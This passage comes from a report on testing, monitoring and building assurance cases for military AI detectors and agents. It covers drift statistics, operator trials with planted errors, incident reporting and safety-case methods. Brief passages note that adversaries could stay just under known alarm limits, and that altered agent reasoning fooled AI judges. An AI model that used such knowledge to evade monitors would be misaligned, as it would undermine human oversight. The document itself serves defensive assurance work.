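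Even an alert operator needs time to take back control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to do so at motorway speed in non-emergency conditions. They took about 2 to 26 seconds. A safeguard that allows only enough time for the average driver would fail for the slowest, so a trial should report the slow responses as well as the average.

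Probasco reported that Army leaders hoped to use Maven to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people worked without pause and only one checked each target, they would have 72 seconds per decision. That might be enough time to dismiss an obvious decoy, but probably not to find out that a building has become a clinic. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 suggest that the danger also exists outside laboratories.

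Operators can also trust a system too little and ignore valid warnings. The War Zone reported that in a DARPA test several years ago, a pilot who was convinced that an AI assistant was dangerous switched it off before it could help.

### Testing whether operators reject bad advice

Testers can check the safeguard directly by planting errors. Suppose a crew in a simulation receives 1,000 recommendations, including 100 that the testers know are bad. The crew rejects 60 of the bad ones but also 45 of the 900 good ones. Bad recommendations fall from 10% of those received to about 4.5% of those approved. A second crew that rejected 105 recommendations at random would have the same overall rejection rate but would catch only about ten of the bad ones. The number of times operators overrule a system is therefore a poor measure of whether they are supervising it.

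Planted errors have to be rare. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 image in 100 did. A short test full of errors would therefore make crews look more vigilant than they are. But if only 1% of recommendations are bad, a trial needs 6,000 recommendations to include 60 errors, which would take one crew 100 hours at one a minute. Testers can divide the work among many crews. They should also use several kinds of error, because a clinic missing from the list of protected sites is much harder to spot than a tank reported in the middle of a lake.

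For each error, testers should record when evidence against the recommendation became available, when someone first questioned the recommendation and when the crew stopped it. They can then compare the time the crew stopped it with the moment the strike could no longer be cancelled. They also need to check that the crew had a source that could reveal the error. If the only evidence is in a database that the agent never opened and the operator cannot open, more training will not help.

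Richard and colleagues note that people can calibrate their reliance on a system only if they know how well it performs. If an agent changes with use, what an operator learned in March about when to doubt it may be wrong by June.

In 2023 the Pentagon began setting up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, hosted by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, to work on such problems. GovCIO Media reported that Kim Sablon, then the Pentagon's principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, described a need to think about the balance of roles between people and machines and the different levels of autonomy. Calibrated trust means relying on a system when it is likely to be right and checking or rejecting its advice when it is likely to be wrong, so more trust is not always better. Henley's account of DASH 3 presents operators' growing trust as a success.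 It may be one, but only if their trust grew faster for the good tools than for the bad ones.

Questionnaires alone cannot show whether operators rely on a system, because people may say they trust it and still check it, or say they distrust it and not check it. Scielzo, a human systems specialist at the training company CAE USA, reported a study in which 28 participants each carried out several missions. The experimenters combined trust and workload questionnaires with mission performance, records of how people used the interface, and readings from a wrist sensor. Some of the measures predicted both trust and performance. With so few participants, this result supports trying the measures in a larger trial, but not approving a system.

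### When people and AI do better together

The evidence on human supervision is mixed. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average did worse than the better of the people or the AI working alone.

The effect varied around this average depending on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, adding the AI tended to help, apparently because they knew when to overrule it. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the AI was better, adding people tended to make its results worse. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

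This pattern would suggest letting the tool plan without review if the 97% and 48% from DASH 3 held up in realistic conditions, but the 106 experiments mostly covered civilian tasks in which no adversary was trying to deceive the AI. An enemy who finds a weakness can reduce a tool's 97% to, for example, 30%, and a human reviewer might then be the only person able to notice. A trial run only in conditions where the tool works well would make the reviewer seem unnecessary.

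Design and training can also make people better reviewers. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested interfaces that made people think before accepting AI advice, for example by having them decide first or wait for the AI's answer. These interfaces reduced overreliance on the AI more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Testers who ask crews which version of a tool they prefer may therefore choose the one whose errors crews are most likely to accept.

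## Monitoring systems after they are fielded

A vehicle detector that did well in spring trials may do worse by autumn because the leaves have fallen, the enemy has repainted its trucks or the contractor has updated the model. Monitoring can reveal this decline only if someone keeps the right records and compares them with the test results. That person also needs the authority to act on any difference.

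### The monitoring loop

For each image, the unit would log the time, place and sensor, the model's version, its confidence score and what the analyst did with any alarm. Without the version number, nobody could tell afterwards whether the model or the terrain had changed. If anyone later found out what was really there, the unit would log that too. An agent's log also needs every search and tool call the agent made and every memory it drew on.

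A program then compares recent records with a baseline, usually the behaviour that testers measured before fielding, and raises an alarm if the difference passes a set limit. The analysts need the alarm at once because they are using the output. The programme office needs it to look for the cause, and the commander who accepted the residual risk needs it to decide whether to keep accepting that risk. An alarm that reaches only the contractor may lead to a fix in six weeks, but it won't help anyone using the system before then.

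The mildest response is a restriction, such as not using the infrared camera at dusk. Rolling back to the previous version helps if an update caused the problem, but not if the cause was a change in conditions, such as snow. A retest can show how far the problem extends, and the commander can withdraw the system if the problem is too serious. Agreeing on the limits and responses beforehand is best, because a unit that has come to depend on a detector will find reasons to keep using it.

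The Pentagon's checklist for responsible AI (RAI), *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, covers much of this loop. Project teams should watch for drift, changes in the operational context, unplanned uses, operator errors and the loss of operators' skills. They should have procedures to deactivate or roll back a system that behaves in unintended ways, and should write down the conditions under which it will be retired automatically. The checklist sets no numerical limits and does not specify who receives an alarm, so each programme must decide both.

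### What can drift

| What changes | Example | How to detect it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Snow covers the ground | Compare the brightness, contrast and other features of new images with the test images | A new decoy in otherwise ordinary images |
| Performance | Fewer alarms are correct | Compare outputs with confirmed facts | Errors that nobody confirms |
| An agent's behaviour | The agent checks for protected buildings less often | Compare its searches and tool use with earlier runs | Bad advice that it reaches by the usual steps |

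Input monitoring needs no confirmed answers, so it can warn within minutes. But a warning is only a reason for doubt, since the detector may work well in snow. Performance monitoring measures how well the detector works, which is what the commander cares about, but it is slower because it needs confirmed answers.

### How long it takes to be sure

Suppose the detector's precision in testing was 90%, and once it is in service, analysts check 50 randomly chosen alarms each day. If precision has not changed, about 45 should be correct. The daily number of correct alarms varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(n × p × (1 − p)), where n is the number of checks and p is the precision. For 50 checks, this is √(50 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 2.1.

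Suppose 45 of a detector's 50 daily alarms are expected to be correct, but one day only 40 are. That is 2.4 standard deviations low, but an unchanged detector would do this badly on about one day in 40. A unit that reacted to every such day would react needlessly about nine times a year, and a command with 20 detectors would do so once every two days.

The analysts keep checking, and by the end of the week 290 of 350 alarms have been correct. They expected 315, with a standard deviation of 5.6, so the result is 4.5 standard deviations low. A result this low would occur by chance less than once in 30,000 weeks. The week's precision of 83% is slightly better than the 80% on the bad day, but it is much stronger evidence of a decline because it is based on more alarms. To gather that evidence, the unit had to use a worse detector for a week.

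Small declines take much longer to establish, because halving the size of the decline roughly quadruples the number of checks needed. If precision falls to 80%, the expected result is three standard deviations low after 81 checks, which take less than two days. If it falls to 88%, reaching that point takes about 2,000 checks, or almost six weeks.

These figures assume the alarms are independent. If each day's 50 alarms come from one flight and have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, and the bad week is only 1.8 standard deviations low. The analysts would learn more by checking a few alarms from each of many flights.

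Checking alarms also doesn't show how many vehicles the detector misses. Suppose the drones photograph 100,000 tiles a week, of which 1,000 hold vehicles. The detector finds 900 of the vehicles and raises 100 false alarms. Then dust on the lenses lowers the contrast, and the detector raises half as many alarms, 450 correct and 50 false. Precision is still 90%, so the daily check looks normal, but recall has fallen from 90% to 45%. The unit might notice the drop in alarms, but there would also be fewer alarms if half the vehicles had driven away.

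To measure recall, analysts have to search tiles in which the detector found nothing. Before the dust, 1,000 such tiles would contain about one missed vehicle, and afterwards they would contain five or six. At 50 tiles a day, searching 1,000 takes 20 days. The unit can speed this up by checking whether the detector also found vehicles reported by a patrol or a radar. An input monitor might have caught the problem on the first day by detecting the loss of contrast.

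### Obstacles in military use

A unit seldom learns whether an object its system flagged as a tank really was one. If it can confirm only ten alarms a week, it needs eight weeks instead of two days to recognise that precision has fallen to 80%. The confirmed alarms are also not a random sample, because commanders send patrols and second drones to check the targets that matter most.

Analysts who work with a detector every day tend to agree with it, so their own judgement is a poor substitute for confirmation. Suppose precision falls to 80%, so that 10 of the 50 alarms are wrong, and the analysts accept half of those as real. They will record 45 correct alarms, the number they would expect from a detector that is working properly. Some of the checks should therefore go to people who have not seen the detector's output.

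Poor connections and classification leave further gaps in the monitoring data. A drone at the front may send back only its alarms and keep the other images on board, where they are lost if the enemy shoots it down. On a classified network, the developer's engineers may not have clearance to see the images that the model got wrong. A unit can instead send out small summaries, such as average contrast and alarm counts, which may be enough to detect a problem but are rarely enough to explain it.

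Vendor updates can make the baseline obsolete. Speakers told the National Academies study that a fielded model's performance could change significantly with every update. The study therefore calls for regression testing after retraining, which repeats earlier tests to check whether anything got worse. If an update arrives in the same week as the first snow, running the old and new versions on the same images will separate the effect of the update from that of the snow. Frequent updates also limit what monitoring can detect. If it takes six weeks of checks to reveal a two-point decline, a unit that gets a new commercial model every month will replace each model before it can detect a decline of that size.

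### Agents that change without an update

In 2023 the National Academies study noted that most AI models at the time did not learn in the field. Developers trained a model, tested it and deployed it, so a unit could tell from the version number which test results applied. The version number is not enough for an agent with memory, because the agent's behaviour can change while its software stays the same. Richard and colleagues found that monitoring practice is more mature for data than for agents' behaviour. They also found that regression practice offers no method for measuring a fielded system again to set a new reference (re-baselining) after such a change.

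Testers first need to know how much an agent's behavior varies when nothing has changed. They can run it many times on the same task with the same model, tools and starting memory, and treat the spread of results as normal. MI9, a monitoring framework that Richard and colleagues describe, then measures how much an agent's pattern of tool use has changed. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which on the usual scale is 0 for identical patterns and 1 for patterns with nothing in common.

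Suppose a targeting agent in testing sent 40% of its queries to an imagery archive, 40% to intercepted messages and 20% to a register of protected sites. In service, the shares are 50%, 45% and 5%. The register's share has fallen by three quarters, but the divergence is only about 0.04, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation. As with average recall, a summary figure can hide the change that matters most, so a monitor for this agent should count its register checks separately.

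Some monitors keep updating their baseline so that harmless changes do not set off alarms. Richard and colleagues warn that such a baseline can hide a slow decline. A monitor that compares each month only with the last may never raise an alarm if an agent skips slightly more checks each month. They recommend also keeping a fixed reference and preventing adversaries from learning the alarm limits, since they could then stay just within them.

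A frozen twin, a copy of the agent kept exactly as testers approved it, can serve as the fixed reference. A navy, for example, could keep a twin of the agent that maintains its shared picture of ships and aircraft, and regularly give the twin a sample of live inputs. If the fielded agent's outputs differ from the twin's by more than the twin's own outputs vary between runs on the same inputs, the fielded agent's memory has probably changed its behaviour. The change may be an improvement, such as when the agent has learned that a certain radar exaggerates the size of ships. The comparison will not reveal a flaw that both copies share.

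Engineers can look for the cause by replaying recorded inputs with different parts of the memory altered or removed. This is easiest if the agent labels each memory with its source when storing it, but Richard and colleagues report that agents seldom do this. Correcting the error can also be difficult. If the agent has recorded a fishing boat as a warship, deleting the record may leave conclusions based on it in summaries and in other agents' memories. Restoring Monday's copy of the memory would remove an error that entered on Tuesday, but also everything true that the agent has learned since then.

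### Evidence that expires

Richard and colleagues propose that test evidence should expire under defined conditions and that someone should be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Officials would, in effect, keep making the decision to field a system. The evidence might expire after six months, or as soon as the unit moves to a new theatre, adds an agent to the team or observes behaviour outside the normal range. They compare this last condition to re-accreditation in aviation and nuclear power.

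Change control plans, which American regulators accept for medical devices, could also be used for military AI. The manufacturer describes in advance its planned changes and how it will test them, and changes within the approved plan need no new application. A plan for a vehicle detector might allow monthly retraining as long as recall stayed above 70% in every listed condition, but require a full retest for a new type of camera.

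Approval for autonomous weapons already has limits of this kind. As the RAI checklist notes, Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review for a variant of an approved weapon if it differs too much from what the reviewers approved. These differences can be in its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or the countermeasures the enemy is likely to use. An adversary's adaptation can therefore help take a weapon outside its approval. No equivalent rule covers targeting software that leaves the choice to a person.

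An expiry date on a system's approval is awkward in wartime. If the system shuts down automatically, a unit could lose it in the middle of a battle, but if the approval renews automatically, the date has no effect. A reasonable default would be to restrict the system to its best-tested uses until a named officer who is senior enough to refuse signs an extension that states which evidence is out of date.

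If a system's precision has fallen from 90% to 80% and engineers set 80% as the new baseline, the alarms will stop, although nobody has decided that 80% is good enough. The official who accepted the original risk should therefore approve each new baseline.

Staged fielding limits the damage while evidence accumulates. A unit could first run the detector in shadow mode, on live images but with its alarms hidden from analysts. One trained crew could use it next, and then the whole squadron. Each stage needs a condition for moving on, such as 300 independent checks without a dangerous error, which would put the rate of such errors below about 1% in the conditions of that stage. Without such a condition, the system will probably advance because time has passed.

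The main gap in all these proposals is that they lack a threshold for how much a system's behaviour must change, and in what way, before an organisation should retest it, roll it back or retire it. Richard and colleagues call this a primary unresolved issue.

### What continuous authorisation checks

The Pentagon already has a form of continuing approval for software, but it concerns cybersecurity. An authorisation to operate traditionally lasted for a fixed period, often three years, after which the team had to assemble the paperwork again. A 2022 Pentagon memorandum allowed a team to earn a continuous authorisation instead if it monitored its security controls constantly, could respond to attacks in real time and built its software in an approved development pipeline.

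Such a pipeline scans each new version for known vulnerabilities, checks where its components came from and looks for unsafe settings. Once the software is running, other tools monitor it for intrusions. This lets a team release a security fix within hours instead of months.

None of these checks measures whether the detector finds vehicles. A retrained version with 40% recall could pass them all, and so could an agent that had stopped consulting the register of protected sites. A team can add a performance test to its pipeline and block any version that does worse than the previous one on images the developer has never seen. That would catch a bad update, but it would miss a drop in performance caused by the enemy changing its camouflage while the model stays the same.

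### Monitoring programmes on the public record

No American or British defence or intelligence agency appears to have published regular drift measurements for an AI system in service. Secrecy may not be the only reason for the lack of published measurements, since Richard and colleagues cite a 2026 review that found drift detection is rare in deployed systems generally.

The best public evidence comes from people who used or ran Maven. In December 2017 Jack Shanahan, then in charge of the project, told Defense One that its first detectors had been used over terrain that differed from their training video, with more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals. He considered the first five days of a deployment crucial for refining the algorithm. Soldiers later did the same kind of monitoring by eye when they noticed a Maven algorithm getting worse as the weather changed. Both accounts show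 that drift happens and that engineers can respond quickly, but neither gives a rate of decline.

A more formal effort covers weapon platforms. The fiscal 2026 defence act authorised a demonstration of near real-time monitoring. A House Armed Services subcommittee's draft for fiscal 2027 would add at least three platforms, require reports to Congress in 2028 and 2029, and have the department try feeding the data into command, logistics and maintenance systems. The House's December text still lists a section with the same title, "Weapon system platform modernization and cyber hardening", which suggests that the programme mainly concerns the platforms' equipment and security, not the accuracy of their AI.

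### Reporting incidents

Monitoring programs detect only what someone set them up to measure. Incident reports can reveal other problems, especially if one office collects them. An officer who rejects an AI agent's proposal to strike a clinic may think the safeguard worked and not report it. Fifty officers in different units could do the same without anyone seeing the pattern.

Under the RAI checklist, project teams should record near misses in a shared incident repository, but the checklist is only guidance. The House subcommittee's draft would make reporting a legal requirement across the department. The law firm Wiley, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), called the proposed programme the first of its kind but found some of its details vague.

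Under the draft, an incident would include unintended harm, operation outside approved limits, and a material loss of performance in real or realistic conditions. Near misses would also count if they could foreseeably have led to significant harm. The department would have to report exploitable weaknesses even if no one had exploited them yet. A designated official would receive the reports, look for trends and decide whether each case needed a local, programme-level or department-wide response. For programme-level and department-wide cases, the official could coordinate retesting or restrictions on use. The programme would have to give analysts timely access to logs and model information, because they may be unable to explain an incident without them.

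Service members, civilian employees and contractors who reported in good faith would be protected from retaliation. The secretary would send Congress an annual report from 2027 to 2031, in unclassified form with an optional classified annex. Outsiders could learn for the first time how many incidents the department records, though a rise might mean worse systems or more honest reporting.

The draft's strongest safeguard applies only to department-wide cases, for which the department would have to write a corrective action plan and validate that any fixes in it "have been implemented before continued operational use". The department would have to show that the fixes were installed, but not that they work. A serious fault in one targeting system might count as a programme matter, to which the requirement would not apply. The draft does not define "prompt" reporting or require the official to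 be independent of the offices that field AI. These points are based on the wording from May, which may not be final.

### Whether monitoring can replace testing

Advocates of fast fielding have a good case for moving effort from testing to monitoring, because test results go out of date. The Department of Defense guidebook for developmental testers acknowledges that rapid changes in a system's configuration make it harder to generalise from particular tests, and it includes continuous validation of fielded systems in its model of testing. Richard and colleagues agree that some evidence about agents can come only from using them in service.

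Neither source treats monitoring as a replacement for earlier tests. A monitor needs a baseline, and if a unit takes its baseline from the first month of use, a detector that was bad from the start will look stable. Tests also show what to monitor. If a unit knows from laboratory tests that its detector fails on infrared images at dusk, it can track those images separately. Without that result, it would probably watch an average that hides the failure.

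Monitoring also counts errors only after they have happened. In the bad week, about 170 of the detector's 1,000 alarms would have been false, instead of the expected 100. If an analyst rechecks every alarm, the extra 70 take a few hours to check. If each alarm sends coordinates straight to an artillery battery, the unit will have fired at about 70 more wrong places before the weekly check gives a clear result, and a rollback cannot undo that. For a very rare failure, such as mistaking one particular kind of hospital for a barracks, the first sign in service may be the accident itself. An ordinary test might well miss that failure too, but a red team can search for it without hurting anyone.

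Monitoring can therefore replace more testing when someone can catch and correct an error before it does harm. In shadow mode, a targeting system runs against the real enemy before anyone acts on its advice, which gives both sides part of what they want. But shadow mode takes analysts' time, and it cannot show how a crew will behave once they start to rely on the system.

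## How an assurance case is built

An assurance case explains how the evidence about a system bears on its intended use. An official who has to decide on the vehicle detector may now have a sound laboratory report, trial results from operators and a monitoring plan, but without that explanation could still be unsure how they apply to what the squadron wants to do with the detector. If the main claim of an assurance case is about safety, engineers call it a safety case.

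### Claims, evidence and arguments

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the detector finds at least 80% of the vehicles in this desert in daylight". Evidence is what people have observed, such as a test in which the detector found 93% of the vehicles. The argument gives the reasons the evidence supports the claim, in this case that the test images resemble what the drone will photograph. The context fixes what the claim means, including the software version and what counts as a vehicle. An assumption is something the claim depends on but the case does not prove, such as that the enemy has no camouflage nets.

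The argument is the easiest part of an assurance case to leave out, because a good test result seems to need no explanation. Richard and colleagues point out that claims without evidence give unfounded confidence, and that testing is unfocused when it produces evidence without claims. Their main concern with agents is a case that has both claims and evidence but no sound argument connecting them. Such a case looks like assurance, although nobody has examined whether the test results apply to the system in service.

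Engineers often draw the case as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, claims are called goals and appear in rectangles, with the subgoals that support them underneath. A parallelogram holds the strategy for dividing up a goal, and a circle holds a piece of evidence. Context and assumptions have their own symbols. A small diamond marks a goal that nobody has supported yet, so a reviewer can see where to look first.

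The other common notation, claims, arguments and evidence (CAE), comes from the British safety consultancy Adelard. Its diagrams have three main shapes, one for each part. The argument has its own box between the claim and the evidence, so whoever draws the diagram has to write something there. Either kind of diagram can also be written as a table.

### A case for the vehicle detector

Suppose the squadron wants to use version 3 of the detector to choose which images its analysts examine first. The operating envelope is open desert in daylight, with the colour camera and no more haze than the detector could handle in laboratory tests. The top claim is that, within this envelope, the detector helps analysts find more vehicles without an unacceptable risk that a false alarm leads to an attack. This claim rests on three subclaims.

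| Subclaim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The detector finds at least 80% of vehicles in every listed condition | Test report on images that the developer never saw; haze test | The images cover every condition, and the test range resembles the theatre (weakest link) |
| 2. Analysts find more vehicles with the detector than without it, and they reject dangerous false alarms | Trial with 12 crews, including planted errors | The crews had the squadron's training, screens and workload |
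| 3. The squadron will notice a decline and restrict the detector before serious harm occurs | Monitoring plan; rehearsal in which engineers secretly blurred the images | The checks include images without alarms, and a named officer can withdraw the detector |

The case also assumes that the enemy has no camouflage nets and that the network's security keeps intruders from altering the model. The squadron should write both assumptions down, so that an intelligence officer who sees a photograph of a net knows whom to tell.

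A reviewer should also check whether the three subclaims are enough. If analysts spend the whole day on flagged images, they may never open the others. The trial therefore has to count the vehicles that crews found in all the images, because otherwise the second subclaim could hold for the flagged images but not overall.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that the test range resembles the theatre. The testers photographed their own army's trucks, parked on open ground at home. A reviewer could object that the enemy drives different truck models, covers them in dust and parks them beside houses, so 93% recall on the range does not show 80% recall in the theatre.

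The squadron could answer this objection by running the detector in shadow mode over the theatre, but not by collecting more images from the range. If radar and patrols have located 100 vehicles there and the detector finds at least 87 of them, the testers can be 95% confident that its recall is above 80%, provided the sightings are independent. The locations should not come from analysts looking at the same images, because they would overlook some of the same vehicles the detector misses and make it seem better than it is. If the detector finds only 70, the reviewer was right, and the squadron has to narrow the envelope or go back to the developer.

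### How doubt accumulates

Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure of each subclaim. This is a degree of belief, not the 95% of a statistical test. The reviewer then gives each subclaim a 5% chance of being false. If no two of them would be false together, the chance that one is false is 5% + 5% + 5% = 15%. With d₁, d₂ and d₃ for the three doubts, the general rule is:

confidence in the top claim ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃)

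The guaranteed confidence is therefore only 85%. Confidence is about 86% (0.95³) if the doubts are independent, and could be as high as 95% if all three subclaims are true or false together, for example because they depend on the same set of labels. The calculation also holds only if the three subclaims are enough to establish the top claim. A 5% doubt about that lowers the guaranteed confidence to 80%.

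To guarantee 95% confidence in the top claim, the reviewer would have to be about 98.3% sure of each of the three subclaims. It is usually better to strengthen the weakest subclaim first. If the reviewer is 75% sure of the first subclaim and 95% sure of the other two, confidence in the top claim is guaranteed to be at least 65%. Raising the two strong subclaims to 99% lifts that minimum to 73%, while raising the weak one to 95% lifts it to 85%.

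Several pieces of evidence for the same subclaim can reduce the chance that the reviewer is misled. If two tests each have a 10% chance of misleading the reviewer, and they go wrong independently, the chance that both mislead is 1%. But two tests that use the same faulty labels could easily go wrong together. These percentages are judgements rather than measurements, and two sensible reviewers could choose different ones. The arithmetic is most useful for deciding where to gather more evidence.

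### The documents behind the case

The main British rules on what a case must contain are in the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), better known as Defence Standard 00-056. The standard requires contractors to keep a hazard log, which lists each way an accident could happen, its causes and the state of the controls against it. One entry might be that the detector marks a bus as a military truck. The possible accident is an attack on the bus, and the control is a rule that analysts must confirm every target with a second source. The entry stays open until the trial with planted errors has shown that analysts follow the rule.

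The data and model records let a reviewer check what the detector learned from. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive known as JSP 936, requires teams to record the provenance of data from its collection until the AI uses it. A model for real-world use must come with a record of its assumptions, dependencies, and known errors and weaknesses. Anyone who wants to reuse the model elsewhere must first use that record to understand the risk.

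Test reports should give the software version and the results for each condition, including the failures. The monitoring plan sets the alarm limits and names the people who must respond. Finally, someone has to accept the remaining risk in writing. Under the British standard, a contractor can write the safety case, but only an accountable person can judge that a risk is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means that reducing it further would cost grossly more than it is worth.

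Few commanders will read the whole file, so contractors write a safety case report with the main argument, its assumptions and the shortfalls in the evidence. If the contract calls for it, they also write a command summary of the limits on safe use. For the detector, this summary could be half a page, starting with the limits related to camouflage nets.

Contractors also have to look for counter-evidence, which is evidence that the system does not meet its safety requirements. The standard warns that autonomous systems may behave unexpectedly by design, so engineers must work out whether a surprising action was intended or unsafe. The contractor may not have to hand over the safety case, so a ministry that wants another company to take over support has to make sure the contract entitles it to the case.

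### Updating the case after a change

If the contractor retrains the detector and delivers version 4, the testers have to repeat the test for the first subclaim because the existing report describes version 3. JSP 936 requires them to check both existing and new behaviour. The trial with 12 crews may still apply if version 4 raises about as many false alarms as version 3, and of the same kinds. The monitoring plan needs a new baseline. Because the case links each piece of evidence to a subclaim, the squadron can see what to repeat and does not have to start again.

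The case can also become outdated even if the software stays the same. If a patrol finds a camouflage net, one of its assumptions no longer holds, and the officer responsible should restrict use of the detector until someone has tested it on vehicles under nets.

Defence Standard 00-056 calls for immediate changes to the safety case when a system changes, but also notes that updating documents costs money and that someone has to judge when it is necessary. An out-of-date case can lead to a wrong estimate of the risk. With monthly releases, a team has to make this judgement every month, and a busy team will be tempted to decide each time that the change was too small to matter.

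### Two methods for building a case

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposed a common method for American defence programmes. The team came from the Pentagon's central AI office, the non-profit research organisation MITRE and Johns Hopkins University. Every case in their framework has the same top claim, that the system will achieve its intended outcomes within its defined scope, throughout its life, without unacceptable risks. The claim includes effectiveness, so a detector that caused no harm but found nothing would not meet it.

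In the first of three phases, the programme describes the need and the system, including foreseeable misuse. It also writes the subclaims and decides what evidence they need and who will review it. In the second, it tests the system, fixes problems, checks the fixes and repeats this until the reviewers accept the case. In the third, which lasts as long as the system is in service, the programme monitors the system and reassesses it at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever an unexpected risk appears.

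The framework's main advantage is that it combines separate reviews. Kapusta and colleagues give the example of a robot. Security testers look for ordinary software flaws and a safety board checks the mechanical parts, but neither examines whether a doctored image could make the robot move dangerously. In a single assurance case, someone would have to support the claim that the robot moves safely when an enemy tries to deceive it, so the missing evidence would be obvious.

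Kapusta and colleagues also expect the framework to speed up fielding, because programmes would know what reviewers want and could use the same test report for several reviewers. This is plausible, but they give no worked example or measurement of time saved. They leave each programme to set the acceptable level of risk, the test methods and the division of responsibilities. They count a system as assured once the relevant people have enough confidence in it and have accepted its assurance case, so the standard a system must meet depends heavily on how demanding those people are.

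A more detailed method for the learned component itself comes from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, combined a development process with safety case patterns, which are argument templates that a team fills in for its own system. AMLAS has six stages, and the detector could go through them as follows:

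1. Scoping: engineers describe the drone, the desert and the part that the detector plays in possible accidents.
2. Safety requirements: they turn "do not attack buses" into something measurable, such as a maximum rate at which the detector marks buses as trucks.
3. Data management: they show that the images include enough buses, from the right heights and angles.
4. Model learning: they record how they trained the model and why they chose this design.
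5. Verification: they test it on images kept apart from development.
6. Deployment: they check that it still meets the requirements on the drone's own computer and camera.

Each stage produces evidence and a piece of the argument, so the team builds the case during development instead of reconstructing it afterwards. The British defence policy JSP 936 uses some of the same ideas. It requires data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, a list it takes from a paper by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson. Calinescu and Paterson also worked on AMLAS.

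AMLAS covers only the component. The York programme later published SACE, an eight-stage method for the whole system in its surroundings (Lloyd's Register Foundation, *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*). The squadron would need something like SACE for the second and third subclaims, which depend on people.

### Ten narrower claims for agents

Neither method determines what a programme can reasonably claim about an agent. Richard and colleagues propose ten claims, each much narrower than "this agent is acceptable for command and control". The first three are about whether testers can specify what the agent should do, the next three are about whether its behaviour stays stable, and the last four are about whether several agents work together as expected.

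| Claim | Possible evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a limited role in stated conditions | Scenarios sampled from a declared envelope | An enemy makes the conditions hard to declare |
| Testers can recognise a bad plan behind an acceptable answer | Review of each step | Review is slow, and AI judges make mistakes |
| Software checks high-consequence actions before they happen | Rules that block forbidden actions | Many mission goals are too vague to become rules |
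| Testers can tell a real change from normal variation | Repeated runs of the same task | A steady average can hide unstable tasks |
| Engineers can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified | Replays with altered memory | Agents seldom record where a memory came from |
| Corrections reach everything that depends on an error, in time | Tests of deletion and repair across memories | Harm may occur before every copy is corrected |
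| Confidence in single agents holds for the team | Tests of the whole team in different arrangements | Results cover only the scenarios tried |
| Testers can observe what agents pass to each other | Deliberately distorted messages | Free text has no fixed specification |
| Testers can trace a team's failure and measure how errors spread | Faults planted at handovers | Checks miss messages that are well formed but false |
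| Testers can detect behaviour that arises only in the team | Monitoring of how agents interact | Nobody has validated the alarm limits |

The third claim is probably the easiest to support for an agent that prepares targets. A short program could block any strike option unless the agent had first checked the register of protected sites. But this would not show that the register was up to date or that the agent had properly used what it found.

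The second claim is harder to support, especially if an AI judge reviews the steps. Richard and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. An enemy who could influence what the agent writes might hide a bad plan from the judge. Richard and colleagues consider such judges suitable for exploring results and choosing which runs people should read, but not for certifying a system.

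The case for a team of agents with long memories might need all ten claims. With 95% confidence in each claim, confidence in the whole case could be as low as 50%, and would be about 60% if the doubts were independent. A programme can raise that figure by fielding a single agent and erasing its memory after every task. The four claims about teams would then no longer apply and the three about stability would be much easier to support, but the agent would be less useful. None of the ten claims covers whether operators can supervise the agent, so a case for Agent Network would need at least one more.

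### British and American rules

Britain requires safety cases for much of its military equipment, and kept the requirement after the loss of a Nimrod aircraft in 2006 exposed serious flaws in that aircraft's safety case. The current edition of Defence Standard 00-056, Issue 8 (October 2023), changed every "should" in its requirements to "shall". The standard binds a contractor only through the contract, which can leave out requirements that do not apply, and it covers only risks to life. A contractor would have to address the danger that the detector marks a bus as a truck, but would not have to show that it finds enough trucks unless missing them could get someone killed.

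Engineers normally trace each safety requirement to the part of the software that fulfils it. This may be impossible in a learned model, in which case the standard requires the contractor to provide another argument instead that the system meets the requirement.

JSP 936 requires teams to analyse the safety risks of AI and include them in the wider safety case, so the drone's safety case would cover the detector. It does not call for a separate assurance case for AI. It requires compliance with Defence Standard 00-056 "where appropriate", and allows a team to argue that the AI is no riskier than the people or equipment it replaces. A team must not adopt an AI system if the uncertainty about how to assure it is too great.

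The latest public version of JSP 936 appears to be 1.1, from November 2024. Its cover note calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools were still in development. Part 2, which holds the guidance, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a military AI ethics tool. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, has warned that AI's risks may be hard to quantify in a system's safety case. For now, it sees no way to prescribe a solution without "architectural mitigation", which means designing the rest of the aircraft so that an AI mistake cannot cause an accident.

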